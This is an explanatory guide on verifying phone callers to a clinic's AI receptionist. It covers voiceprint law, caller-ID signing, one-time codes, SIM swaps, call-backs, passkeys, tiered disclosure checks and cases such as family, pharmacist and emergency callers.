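HIPAA counts voiceprints among the details that can identify a patient, so a clinic has to protect a stored voice sample as protected health information. Some states also regulate voiceprints directly. The best known of these laws, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires organisations to tell people in writing what they are collecting and why, and to get a written release first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment stopped them from claiming that amount again for every repeated scan.

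BIPA's health exemption covers information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and information that an organisation collects, uses or stores for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the second category isn't limited to patients' information, so it could cover nurses' fingerprints that hospitals used to control access to medicine cabinets.

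A clinic that uses voiceprints only to verify patients has a good argument that this is part of its health care operations. The argument is weaker if its vendor also uses the voiceprints to improve products for banks. A patient calling from home may not be in a "health care setting", so a clinic would be unwise to rely on the first part of the exemption. Getting written consent at enrolment avoids most of the dispute.

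Washington's biometric law has a similar exclusion for information used under HIPAA. The Texas law requires notice and consent before a company captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, and lets the state attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. It exempts voiceprints held by financial institutions but has no matching exemption for clinics. A product designed for a bank's phone line may therefore need different consent procedures at a Texas hospital. So may a system that enrols all callers without telling them, because a patient's daughter or pharmacist may never have signed the clinic's forms.

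## Phone numbers, one-time codes and call-backs

A possession check requires the caller to prove control of a phone, account or device already linked to the patient. This is much harder to fake than a birth date, because an impostor who knows the patient's birth date and can clone her voice usually doesn't have her phone. The check can still fail if someone else is holding the phone or if the contact details in the patient's record are wrong.

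### Caller ID and signed calls

Caller ID is the least demanding possession check. If an incoming call shows Anna Reed's mobile number, the clinic's software treats the caller as Anna. But the calling side supplies that number and can supply one other than its own. A hospital may do this legitimately to show its main number on calls from every ward. Fraudsters use the same feature to display someone else's number, which is called spoofing.

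The US phone industry's answer is STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, requires on internet-based phone networks. It works in three steps:

1. The phone company that puts the call onto the network attaches a digitally signed record. It contains the company's name, the calling number and a letter (A, B or C) for how much the company knows about the caller.
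2. The record travels with the call through any other companies on the route.
3. The company that delivers the call checks the signature with a public key. If someone has altered the record on the way, the check fails.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for tightening the system, explains the three attestation levels:

| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
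|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, knows which customer is calling, and has verified that customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad, or can't meet the conditions for A or B |

Many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) put the share of signed calls at 38.0%, an 18-month low. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the share had risen to 54.8%, the highest the company has seen, but that only 33.8% of calls had A-level attestation. TransNexus sells call-signing software and counts calls that reach its own customers, so the national figures may differ. At the August 2026 rate, a clinic that required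 A-level attestation would reject about two in three calls.

Whether a patient's call arrives signed depends largely on which companies carry it. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* cites figures from TNS, a call-analytics company, showing that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Older networks can't carry the signature, so a call loses it if any part of the route uses one.

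Carriers also sometimes give an A attestation to calls that don't deserve it. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health care providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B, according to the FCC. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls carrying a deepfake of President Biden's voice, because it relied on its customer's general assurance that the numbers were legitimate.

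Even when a phone company honestly gives a call an A attestation, it is vouching for its customer, who may not be the person speaking. Anna's husband Tom may pay for the family's four lines, and a teenager may borrow any of the phones. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that call authentication often does not let the people who answer "know who is calling".

Caller ID is still useful for finding the likely record, and a failed signature on a call from Anna's number is a good reason for a stronger check. A low attestation level is much weaker evidence of spoofing, because a patient calling from abroad may get a C. Convo, a video relay company for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may get one too. The AI receptionist may see only the number, so the clinic has to ask its phone provider whether it passes the level on.

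### One-time codes

A one-time code tests whether the caller can receive messages at the number on file. The software generates a random number, sends it by text or automated voice call, and asks the caller to repeat it. As with personal facts, an ordinary program checks the caller's answer, so the language model never receives the correct code.

NIST requires a one-time code to have at least six random digits, expire within ten minutes, and work only once. Six digits allow a million combinations, so an impostor with five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code. Someone who made five guesses against each of 10,000 patients would have about a 5% chance of getting into at least one record. Guessing is therefore a minor concern if the software limits attempts.

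A correct code proves that somebody on the call could read or hear a message sent to that number in the last few minutes. That person may have picked up a locked phone and read the text from the screen. If the code goes out by voice call, an answering machine may record it, so the software should wait for a key press before speaking it. A patient with one landline and no call waiting can't receive a voice code while she is using that line to talk to the clinic, so she needs a call-back instead.

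NIST doesn't allow these codes to be sent by email. An email account may be open on several devices, and anyone who has the password can read the code from anywhere.

### When someone takes over the number

A SIM is the card or built-in chip that links a phone number to a handset. In a SIM swap, an impostor persuades the patient's mobile company to move her number to a SIM he controls. He then receives her calls and texts, including any one-time codes.

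In 2019, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested how well US carriers prevented unauthorized SIM swaps (*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*). They opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five carriers, and research assistants then called to ask for a new SIM. The assistants played an impostor who knew little more than the customer's name and phone number, and their only persuasion was a scripted story about a faulty SIM. They succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts, including all 30 at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon.

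Callers who failed several of the carriers' checks could keep trying until they passed one. In nine of the successful calls, the employee moved the number although the caller had not passed any. Some employees gave callers parts of the answers as hints, and one told the caller whether each guess at a date was getting closer. Lee and colleagues inferred that the carriers' software didn't stop employees from changing an account before authenticating the caller. A clinic has the same weakness if its AI receptionist is instructed to verify callers before opening a record but the software doesn't enforce this.

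These results are too old to use as current success rates. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers, and a small follow-up found tentative signs of better protection on monthly contracts. Lee and colleagues suspected that people on low incomes were at greater risk because they were more likely to have prepaid plans.

The FCC (2023) later adopted rules that require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any request to move it. According to an FCC fact sheet, carriers must also keep customer data from employees until the caller has been authenticated. In July 2024 the FCC postponed all of the rules until the White House budget office finished a review (tlp.law, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024). Nelson Mullins' *CPNI Privacy Cyber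 Security and TCPA Update* reports that the office gave its approval in January 2025, but the rules still needed a notice in the Federal Register before taking effect. A clinic should check their status before relying on them.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. That is fewer than one in 1,000 of the complaints the bureau's internet crime centre received. A patient who never learned that someone had used her number to hear her test results would not be counted. Still, a SIM swap takes effort and cuts off the victim's phone service, which she will probably notice. For most patients, a relative with access to the phone is a more likely threat.

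NIST advises organisations to look for warning signs such as a recent SIM change before they send a code. A clinic can buy this information from some messaging companies. Nearly everyone with a new SIM has just bought a new phone, so the clinic should use another check rather than refuse the caller.

### When the patient gives the code away

An impostor doesn't need the patient's phone if he can get her to tell him the code. He calls the clinic claiming to be Anna while he or an accomplice, pretending to be the clinic, talks to the real Anna on another line. The clinic texts Anna a code, she reads it aloud, and the impostor repeats it to the AI receptionist. NIST doesn't consider any code that people copy by hand phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the conversation it was meant for.

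Judging by FBI figures, criminals appear to deceive customers on a larger scale than they take over customers' phone numbers. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, not all involving a one-time code, with losses of $359.7 million. It links this crime to people who impersonate banks' support staff.

AI receptionists make the problem worse by asking patients to read out codes over the phone, which banks have spent years telling customers never to do. A clinic therefore can't copy the usual warning, "Never share this code", but it can tell patients to read out a code only if they made the call themselves. For this rule to work, the clinic must never ask for a code on calls it makes. An agent that phones patients about colonoscopy preparation, for example, should ask them to call back on the clinic's published number or use the app.

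The message should also say what the code will release. "Your code is 482913" gives Anna no reason to be suspicious when a stranger says he needs it to confirm an appointment. A better message depends on the request:

| Request | Message to the phone on file |
|---|---|
| Hear a test result | "Elm Clinic: If you did NOT call us, tell no one this code. It lets the caller hear your test results. If you called us, read it out: 482913" |
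| Reset a portal password | "Elm Clinic: If you did NOT call us, tell no one this code. It lets the caller into your online records. If you called us, read it out: 482913" |
| Change a phone number | "Elm Clinic: If you did NOT call us, tell no one this code. It lets the caller replace this phone number on your record. If you called us, read it out: 482913" |

Each version fits in a single 160-character text. The warning comes first because people often stop reading once they reach the code, and because this order may keep the code out of a preview on a locked screen. A clinic should test these suggested wordings with patients before relying on them.

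The software has to limit each code to the request named in the text message. If the text mentions only an appointment, the caller must not be able to use that code to get test results later in the call. The software should store the permitted request with the code and send a new code if the caller asks for something more sensitive.

More detailed messages can also reveal more to anyone who sees the phone, so a clinic whose name shows what kind of treatment it provides could agree on a neutral sender name with the patient in advance.

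### Shared phones and restricted codes

NIST says that public-facing services shouldn't stop different users from registering the same device, such as a family phone that receives codes. This is sensible, since a ban would exclude people who can't afford their own phone. But a code sent to a shared phone proves only that the caller is someone in the household or a visitor.

When the clinic registers a phone number, it can ask whether anyone else uses the phone or sees its messages. The record should note if anyone does, and whose phone it is. The number on a 15-year-old's record is often his mother's, so a code sent there would verify her rather than him. That is fine if the call is about his broken wrist, but not if it is about a confidential test she isn't entitled to hear about.

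NIST classifies codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", and they are currently the only method with that status. A federal agency may use them only if it accepts the risk, offers at least one unrestricted alternative, explains the risks to users, covers those risks in its risk assessment, and has a plan for replacing the codes if NIST stops allowing them. These conditions are a reasonable guide for private clinics too, and they support keeping text codes for now. A clinic that dropped text codes before most patients had something better would probably go back to asking for birth dates.

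### Call-backs to patients

In a call-back, the AI receptionist ends the call and dials the number in the patient's record. This stops spoofing because a false caller ID changes only the number the clinic sees. The return call still goes to the patient's real line, where the patient can say that they never called. Call-backs also stop most voice clones, because an impostor who sounds exactly like the patient still doesn't receive the call.

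A call-back also protects the patient if an impostor tricks her into revealing a code. If the clinic relies on the code alone, an impostor who gets Anna to read out the six digits can give them to the agent and hear her result. With a call-back, the agent gives the result to whoever answers the phone on file, so the impostor who made the original call doesn't hear it.

The method still fails in several ways:

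- A SIM swap diverts calls as well as texts.
- Call forwarding may send the call elsewhere. Anna may have set it up herself while staying with her sister, or someone with access to her phone may have done it without telling her.
- The number may be out of date. Phone companies give old numbers to new customers, so a stranger may answer. The FCC runs a database of disconnected numbers that organisations can check before dialling.
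- On a shared landline, Tom may answer, or Anna's mother, who sounds like her.

The agent therefore can't treat an answered call as proof. It should ask for the patient by name without mentioning the clinic's specialty or the reason for the call, and then ask her to confirm that she has just phoned. Asking about a personal fact helps because a stranger with a reassigned number won't know the answer, though it won't stop Tom. If a machine picks up, the agent should leave only what the patient's contact instructions allow.

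For human staff, call-backs mean extra work and missed calls. An AI agent can return the call within seconds, but it needs to warn the patient before hanging up, because some people ignore unfamiliar numbers. Call-backs mainly inconvenience people who aren't near the phone on file, such as someone calling from work whose record lists only a home number. An impostor could also harass a patient by triggering repeated call-backs, so the clinic has to limit them.

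### Callers from other clinics and agencies

A patient's record has no phone number for a nurse from another hospital or a public health official. If the AI receptionist calls back on a number the caller gives, the caller chooses who confirms their story, so the clinic has to find the number independently.

The Callier Center, a speech and hearing clinic at the University of Texas at Dallas, describes call-backs to public officials in its policy *Verification of Patient Identification*. Staff may call back on a number from an official directory or from the letterhead of a known place of business. They must record the names of everyone involved, the number they used and where they found it. A directory is the safer source because an impostor can put his own number on a forged letter.

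For an AI receptionist, the procedure could look like this:

1. The agent takes the caller's name, organisation, department and request. It doesn't confirm that the person in question is a patient.
2. It looks up the organisation's main switchboard number in a list that staff maintain. If the organisation isn't on the list, staff find the number in an official directory.
3. The agent or an employee calls the switchboard and asks for the person by name, even if the caller has offered a direct line "to save time".
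4. Once connected, the person must confirm the original request. The clinic then checks whether it may share the information for that purpose.

The last step matters because calling a switchboard can confirm only that someone works there. A police officer may have no legal authority to request the information, and a nurse may want it out of curiosity about a neighbour. The procedure also takes time. Hospital switchboards are usually open overnight but small practices are not, so urgent treatment requests need a route to a staff member who can decide whether to disclose.

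Callier Center's checks are less strict for patients who call than for officials, so an impostor would have an easier time posing as the patient. When a patient makes a request by telephone, its policy is to ask for the patient's name, address and date of birth, plus the name of any personal representative.

### Confirmation in an app, and passkeys

A patient portal or clinic app avoids some weaknesses of text messages. A SIM swap alone doesn't open an app that requires its own login, and there is room on the screen to explain exactly what the caller wants. If Anna is signed in, the app can display "Someone on the phone is asking to hear your 2 December blood test" and show a code to read out. Alternatively, the agent can read out a number for her to type into the app.

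NIST no longer accepts an "Approve" button in place of the code. Attackers have sent people repeated approval requests until they pressed the button to stop the requests. Copying a number makes it more likely that the patient is taking part in the call, although a fraudster on another line can still talk her through it.

Passkeys improve the login itself. When the patient sets one up, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the clinic's website. At each login, she unlocks the device, often with a fingerprint or face, and it uses the secret key to sign a challenge from the site. The passkey works only with the site's real web address, so a fake site can't collect anything useful. This is why NIST counts WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, as resistant to phishing.

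That protection doesn't automatically extend to a phone call. Suppose the agent texts Anna a link, she signs in with her passkey, and the system marks the caller as verified. The passkey proves that Anna signed in to the real site, but not that she is the person on the call. An impostor could call the clinic and persuade Anna to open the link while he is on the line. A better design lets her sign in to the app first and start the call from there. The app passes a short-lived token to the phone system with the call, so Anna has no code to read out and the system has no separate login to match to the call.

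Many patients can't or don't use these methods. According to the US health department's national survey, about a third of people didn't look at an online medical record or patient portal in 2024. Some of those who did will have forgotten their passwords, and a login can't verify a caller who is calling because she can't log in. Lee and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures from 2019, when 81% of US adults had a smartphone and 15% had a simpler mobile phone. Smartphone ownership has grown since then, but clinic patients tend to be older and sicker than the general population.

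### One identity for every clinic

A patient who sees several doctors may need a separate login for each. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes, head of the health data company b.well, has had to deal with more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. Valdes called for "one universal modern identity" that would work across all the organisations holding a patient's records.

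Companies such as ID.me and CLEAR offer reusable identities, as does the US government through Login.gov. A person typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the service checks that they match. She can then use the same account with other organisations, which receive confirmation of her identity and don't have to repeat the check. For a clinic, this is much better evidence of identity than a portal account that someone opened with a birth date.

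After verifying a caller's identity, the clinic still has to find the right record, and it may have two patients named Anna Reed. Proof of identity also doesn't establish authority, so even if Valdes proved who she is to all 40 portals, she would still have to show each organisation that she may see her daughter's records. On the phone, the clinic also has to link the login to the person speaking, as it does with a passkey. Someone who takes over a reusable account may gain access to every clinic that accepts it.

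Health Data Management notes that some organisations already use identity verification services, but patients can't necessarily use them everywhere they receive care. People without a current identity document or a decent camera may not be able to enrol. For now, a clinic can accept a reusable identity from patients who have one, but can't require it.

### Changing a phone number or address

A request to update a phone number is the most dangerous one an AI receptionist receives, though it sounds harmless, because every later code and call-back goes to the number on file. Suppose an impostor gives Anna's birth date and changes her number to his own. A week later he asks for her test results, the clinic sends him a code, and he reads it back. The log shows a properly verified call. Anna gets no warning, because the clinic's alerts now go to him too.

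Changing the postal or email address on file can do similar damage if the clinic sends portal activation letters or password resets there. The impostors who called hospital help desks about a broken phone wanted the same kind of change.

NIST treats changing a registered phone number as adding a new way to log in, rather than as correcting a record. A clinic should do the same and combine several safeguards.

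Changing the phone number on file should require a stronger check than usual. The best proof is a code sent to the old number, with a description of what the code will change. A patient who has lost that phone can confirm the change in the app, show identification at the next visit, or have staff verify them by another method the clinic set up before the request. Answering a call to the new number doesn't count as proof, because an impostor could give his own number and answer it.

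**Notice to the old contact details.** The clinic should send a message to the old phone and to at least one other contact on file, such as an email address. The message only needs to read, "Someone asked to change the contact details on your record. If this wasn't you, call us on the number on your clinic card." It must not include the new number or address, because the old phone may now belong to a stranger or to the person Anna has left.

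The clinic can send appointment reminders to the new number straight away if they contain little information, but it shouldn't accept the number for verification until the real patient has had time to object. Lee and colleagues suggested that carriers delay a SIM swap by 24 hours and notify the customer after failed authentication attempts. A clinic could reasonably wait longer, perhaps three days, because patients don't check every message and a delayed change rarely causes them much trouble. If Anna needs a result in the meantime, staff should verify her by another method.

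The clinic should not accept a second change to a patient's contact details while the first is pending. Otherwise an impostor can change the email address, then use it to approve a new phone number. The clinic should also keep the old details so that staff can reverse a fraudulent change.

These rules have to cover every way of changing a phone number in the record. An AI receptionist may refuse to change a number while a web form, a check-in tablet or an insurer's data feed overwrites the same field without any check. The software should therefore store the verification number separately from the ordinary contact number and let only the protected process change the verification number.

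Notifying a patient's old number of a change can be dangerous. A woman who has left a violent husband may be changing her number because he can read messages on the old phone, and a notice would tell him that she is in touch with the clinic. An AI receptionist can't reliably judge when this applies, and an impostor could tell the same story to suppress the warning. The AI receptionist should pass the request to a trained employee before sending anything. The employee can verify the caller's identity in person or by another strong method, and then remove the old number without contacting it.

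## Matching the strength of the check to the request

If a clinic used its strongest check on every call, a patient who only wanted to know when it opens would have to find a code or log in to an app. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, came close to using its strongest check on every call in 2025. Its *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) announced in March that people would no longer be able to change the bank account that receives their benefits just by answering identifying questions over the phone. The agency linked about 40% of the fraud involving such accounts to phone calls.

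In July the Social Security Administration planned stricter identity checks for callers making four other requests: checking a claim, changing an address, getting a tax document, and getting a benefit letter. They would need a one-time PIN, available only by logging in online, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA to make planned ID checks for additional phone transactions ‘entirely optional’* (2025). CNN reported that the agency expected 3.4 million people to decline the PIN and visit an office instead, when getting an appointment took 35 days. The think tank CBPP estimated that the phone restrictions would add nearly three million hours of travel a year. Within two weeks of filing the plan, the agency made the PIN optional.

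The plan required a PIN for both address changes and benefit letter requests. Address changes are riskier, because an impostor can use one to have later letters sent to himself, while a benefit letter mailed to the address on file is of little use to him. When the agency dropped the compulsory PIN, it returned to its older checks for both. With separate rules, it could have kept the PIN for address changes without requiring it from people who only wanted a letter.

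### Six disclosure tiers

A disclosure tier is a group of requests that need the same strength of verification. Some vendors suggest just two tiers. *Voice AI for healthcare*, a guide from the phone-agent company Open, recommends no check for general information and "usually a couple of identifiers" for anything specific to the patient. Under that rule, a caller could give the same two identifiers to learn an appointment time or an HIV test result.

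HIPAA doesn't define verification tiers, so each clinic has to set its own. This arrangement would suit many clinics. From the second row down, the agent also asks for a name and birth date to find the record.

| Request | Harm if the caller is an impostor | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, directions, general advice | None | None | Does not apply |
| Booking a new appointment | False bookings, or an entry in the wrong record | None, but the agent never confirms that a record exists | The agent holds a provisional slot, and staff match it to a record later |
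| Confirming or moving an existing appointment | Someone learns where the patient will be and perhaps why, or cancels her treatment | One-time code to hear or change the details | The agent sends the details to the phone on file and changes nothing |
| Balances and refills | Someone learns what treatment she has had, or collects her medicine | One-time code or call-back, and medicine goes only to the pharmacy on file | The clinic posts the bill to the address on file, and staff handle the refill |
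| Test results | Someone learns a diagnosis | A new code whose message mentions test results, or the clinic's app if the patient shares a phone | The clinic sends the result to the portal or address on file, or staff call the patient |
| Sensitive records and contact changes | An abuser finds the patient, or an impostor receives all her later codes | Two separate checks, one of them by trained staff | The agent discloses and changes nothing, and staff take over |

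An appointment with a named specialist, or at an infusion centre or fertility clinic, can reveal a diagnosis. Many clinics would still use a weaker check for appointments because a date and time seem harmless. Ohio State University's *Disclosure of protected health information over the telephone* limits appointment reminders to the provider's name, the office phone number or the location. That limit is sensible for most departments, but an oncologist's name can still suggest that the patient has cancer.

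It is safer for the agent to use the same check before reading out any existing appointment. If it asked for a code only when the appointment was with a sensitive department, an impostor could infer the kind of appointment from the request. Similarly, if the agent transferred calls to staff only for sensitive test results, a caller could infer from the transfer that the result was sensitive. The agent should therefore also transfer calls about ordinary results that a doctor hasn't reviewed yet, and use the same words in both cases.

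### Raising access during the call

Callers don't have to complete every check at the start. Natera, a diagnostics company whose patients include people with cancer, has an agent that books home blood draws and raises access as the call proceeds. AWS's *Natera’s intelligent appointment scheduling with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the steps:

1. The agent uses the caller's phone number to open a session without access to patient data. In this session it can answer general questions, such as how to prepare for a blood draw.
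2. When the caller wants to confirm an appointment or use health records, the agent asks for personal identifiers. Natera's scheduling process also uses codes sent by text.
3. If the details match, the agent opens a second session tied to that patient and copies the conversation into it, so she doesn't have to repeat herself. It can now use her history but can't look up anyone else's.

This is easier on callers than having to answer a row of questions before they can say what they want, but Natera's agent has only one step up. Once a caller has passed, it retrieves her earlier conversations, her preferences and her activity on the company's other channels. That may be acceptable on a line that mostly books blood draws. A clinic whose agent also reads out results should add another step, so that passing a check to move an appointment doesn't give access to everything else.

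AWS reports that the agent sent every request to the right place in 500 simulated calls. Those tests measured whether the agent did what callers asked, so they don't show how many impostors would have passed the identity check.

### What a second check adds

The value of an extra check depends mostly on how often impostors fail it. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose one caller in 1,000 is an impostor. Genuine callers pass a check of personal facts 95% of the time, and impostors pass it 80% of the time because most have prepared. Genuine callers complete a one-time code 90% of the time, and impostors 2%. A million calls would then turn out like this:

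| Checks used | Genuine callers who pass | Impostors who pass | Impostors among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Facts | 949,050 | 800 | about 1 in 1,190 |
| Code | 899,100 | 20 | about 1 in 45,000 |
| Facts and code | 854,145 | 16 | about 1 in 53,000 |

Before any checks, there are 999 genuine callers for every impostor. Each check multiplies that number by its pass rate for genuine callers divided by its pass rate for impostors. This is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, for the facts check and 0.90 / 0.02, or 45, for the code. Among callers who pass both, there are about 53,000 genuine callers for every impostor.

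Adding the facts check to the code check improves security very little. In a million calls, it stops four more impostors and turns away about 45,000 more genuine callers. The agent still needs a name and birth date to find the record, but a caller who gets an old zip code wrong and then passes the code check is almost certainly the patient.

Together, the checks reject 14.5% of genuine callers (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). Adding the code to the factual questions turns away about 121 more genuine callers for each additional impostor it stops. That is too many when callers only want directions to the car park, but reasonable when they want a test result, provided the genuine callers turned away can get their answers another way without much delay.

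The exchange also depends on how common impostors are, which nobody knows for clinics. Fortune (2025) reported on an internal Social Security document that found only two of 110,000 claims highly likely to be fraudulent, or one in 55,000. At that rate, the code in the example would turn away more than 6,000 genuine callers for each impostor it stopped. But the Social Security figure includes only fraud the agency could recognise. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that up to 72% of people whose transactions the agency flagged didn't resubmit them. These people may include both impostors and people who were entitled to the money but gave up.

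Two Social Security employees told Nextgov/FCW that claims fraud and bank account fraud are generally regarded as separate problems. The risk of fraud is likely to vary between requests to a clinic too. An impostor gains nothing by asking about opening hours, so impostors probably make up a much larger share of callers who want to change a phone number than of callers overall.

### Three facts from one file

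Multiplying the two ratios is reasonable when one check is a fact and the other is a texted code, because a stolen file doesn't help an impostor receive the text. Multiplying the ratios for several facts isn't reasonable if an impostor could find them all in the same file.

AWS's *Agent customization* page for Amazon Connect Health lists three verification steps. The agent can ask for a phone number or medical record number, then a birth date, then a zip code or the last four digits of a Social Security number. A single data breach could expose the answers to all three steps.

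Suppose, as before, that genuine callers get each fact right 95% of the time and impostors 80%. If 80% of impostors have a file with all three facts, 80% will pass a check that asks for all three. A clinic that treated the facts as independent would expect only 51% of impostors to pass (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), leaving about one impostor in every 1,670 callers who pass. But genuine callers have three chances to make a mistake, so only 86% of them get through, and the actual figure is about one impostor in 1,070, which is worse than asking for a single fact.

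In its *Revised Disclosure Desk Reference for Call Centers* (2003), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told staff to ask for a full name, a birth date, the Medicare number and one more item, such as a Social Security number. Medicare numbers at the time usually contained a Social Security number, so one stolen number could supply two of the four answers.

Possession checks can overlap too. Anyone holding the patient's phone can read a texted code and answer a call-back to the same phone. If an impostor could pass several checks with one stolen file or one borrowed phone, the clinic should count them as a single check.

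### A daughter asks about her father's surgery

If a woman calls a hospital to ask how her father is after an operation that morning, HIPAA's rule on family callers lets the hospital answer without proof of her identity, as long as the rule's other conditions are met. *A Health Care Provider's Guide to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives examples of permitted disclosures: a surgeon may tell a spouse about the condition of a patient who is still unconscious, and a hospital may discuss a bill with an adult son who calls about his mother's account. The guide also lets providers wait until the patient can agree.

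Medicare's call centres were stricter. Under the 2003 instructions, a relative without written authorisation usually couldn't get information until the patient had proved her identity and agreed aloud. She could do this on another line and didn't have to stay on the call. Her spoken agreement lasted 14 days, after which she had to agree again or send a written authorisation. If she wasn't available, staff could discuss a specific claim with a relative who gave the patient's name, birth date and Medicare number, along with details of the claim such as the date of service.

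Providers have good reason to use the discretion the law allows. Frightened families want news, and the person who will look after a patient at home needs to know what the patient can eat and lift. The Office for Civil Rights wrote its guide partly to stop providers from withholding information unnecessarily. A rule that always requires the patient's agreement also can't work while the patient is under anaesthetic.

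The legal rule relies on someone who can judge whether a call makes sense, such as a nurse who met the patient's daughter that afternoon. An AI receptionist has never met her and would give the same answer to anyone who knew her father's name and that he was in hospital. A stricter house rule is therefore the better default for software, as long as callers can quickly reach a nurse who may use the discretion the law allows.

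The hospital can avoid most of these transfers by asking the father before surgery whom it may talk to. Staff record each person's name and phone number, what that person may hear, and when the permission ends. When the daughter calls, the agent sends a code to her own phone and tells her only what her father has agreed to.

Suppose the patient's daughter gives the correct code, but the record lists her only as an emergency contact. The code confirms her identity but doesn't show whether her father wants her to hear his biopsy result, so the agent should pass her to a nurse.

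### A divorced father asks about his child's medicine

A man calls about his nine-year-old son's asthma medicine. A code sent to his registered phone confirms who he is, and the record lists him as the boy's father. He and the boy's mother are divorced, so his right to the information may depend on a court order and on state law.

The clinic can't settle this with a stricter rule of its own, as it can for other relatives. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025), a letter to providers, says they may not add their own limits on access by a parent who is the child's personal representative. It also tells them to correct software defaults that wrongly block parents' access, and calls parental access an enforcement priority. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access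 to Medical Records* notes that the letter didn't change the law but shows how the office intends to enforce it.

The HIPAA Journal describes a complaint that Fairview Health Services refused parents access to its patient portal for children over 12. The Office for Civil Rights replied that HIPAA permits parents to access their minor child's records.

The opposite mistake can put a family in danger. A general practice in Hertfordshire, England, gave a five-year-old's records to the child's estranged father despite a specific warning. The 62 pages included contact details for the mother and her parents. The practice was fined £40,000, according to Pulse Today's *Practice hit with £40,000 fine for releasing vulnerable patient’s information*. A better identity check would have made no difference, because the man who received the records really was the child's father.

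Divorce alone is therefore no reason to refuse. CMS told its call centres to check the file for anything that ruled out sharing with the parent, such as a court order. An AI receptionist can do this too if staff have entered the order in a field that the software reads. If it finds no restriction, it can tell the father about the asthma medicine, but it has no reason to read him the mother's address. A request for a full copy of the record should go to staff, who can check it for her contact details before releasing anything.

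Staff sometimes face pressure that doesn't affect software. TMLT's *Case Closed*, a set of case studies from a Texas medical liability insurer, describes a father who was disruptive when he came to a rural clinic for his daughter's record. To limit the disruption, employees gave him the record without asking for his name or photo ID. The clinic said the employees knew who he was, but someone still filed a complaint about the lack of verification. With a written rule, the employees could have cited it when asking for his identification.

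### A pharmacist checks a prescription

A pharmacist might call to ask whether a patient's new blood thinner is safe with her other medicines. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't apply to disclosures for treatment, so the receptionist could share much of the patient's health information with a genuine pharmacist.

CMS's *Privacy and Disclosure of Beneficiary Information to Providers* (2012), a training course for Medicare call centres, sets out a useful order in which staff authenticate the provider, then the patient, and then decide which details to release. To authenticate a provider, they ask for a national provider number, a Medicare number and the last five digits of a tax number. National provider numbers are in a public registry, and former employees may remember all three numbers. Calling a pharmacy back on an independently listed number is a stronger check.

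A call-back can confirm that the request came from the pharmacist, but he might be asking about a neighbour whose prescriptions he has never filled. The agent should check whether the clinic has recently sent that pharmacy a prescription for the patient. If it has, the agent can give him the medicines and allergies relevant to his question. Otherwise, staff should find out why he needs the information. Staff should also take over if he asks about the patient's psychiatric history while filling a prescription for skin cream.

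A caller from an insurer who gives the same proof of identity could still hear only the minimum necessary information. According to the HIPAA Journal, a patient who has paid for a service privately can also require the clinic not to tell her health plan about it.

### A caller claims an emergency

A man calls to say that his wife has collapsed and asks what she is allergic to. If he is telling the truth, a delay could kill her, but urgency is also one of the most common elements of the false stories people use to get private information.

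The agent should tell him to call 911 and immediately connect him to a nurse or doctor, without sending a code first. Natera's agent transfers callers to a human when it detects emergency language, and AWS says Amazon Connect Health quickly routes time-sensitive calls to a person.

The clinician can then weigh how much harm an impostor could do with each piece of information. Knowing about a penicillin allergy could save the patient's life, and most impostors could do little with it. Her new address could help a violent former partner find her, and a paramedic treating her doesn't need it from the clinic. The clinician can disclose the allergy straight away and withhold the address. If the caller claims to be a doctor in another hospital's emergency department, a colleague can ring that hospital's switchboard to check while the clinician is still talking.

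*Section 17*, the verification policy of the Callier Center, a speech and hearing clinic in Texas, waives the usual checks for disclosures made in response to a threat to health or safety. An exception like this needs limits because people can interpret "threat" too broadly. In one case resolved by HHS, a hospital gave the local media a patient's skull X-ray after an unusual sporting accident and said it did so to avert a serious threat. The Office for Civil Rights found that the disclosure didn't meet the standard.

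If the AI receptionist could waive its checks in an emergency, impostors would soon learn to claim one. When a caller reports an emergency, the receptionist should bring in a clinician faster, but its own permissions should stay the same.

### Callers who can't complete the strong checks

In the earlier example, 10% of genuine callers failed to complete the code. If one patient in 20 has no mobile phone and the clinic sends codes only by text, those patients account for half of those failures, and they will fail on every call.

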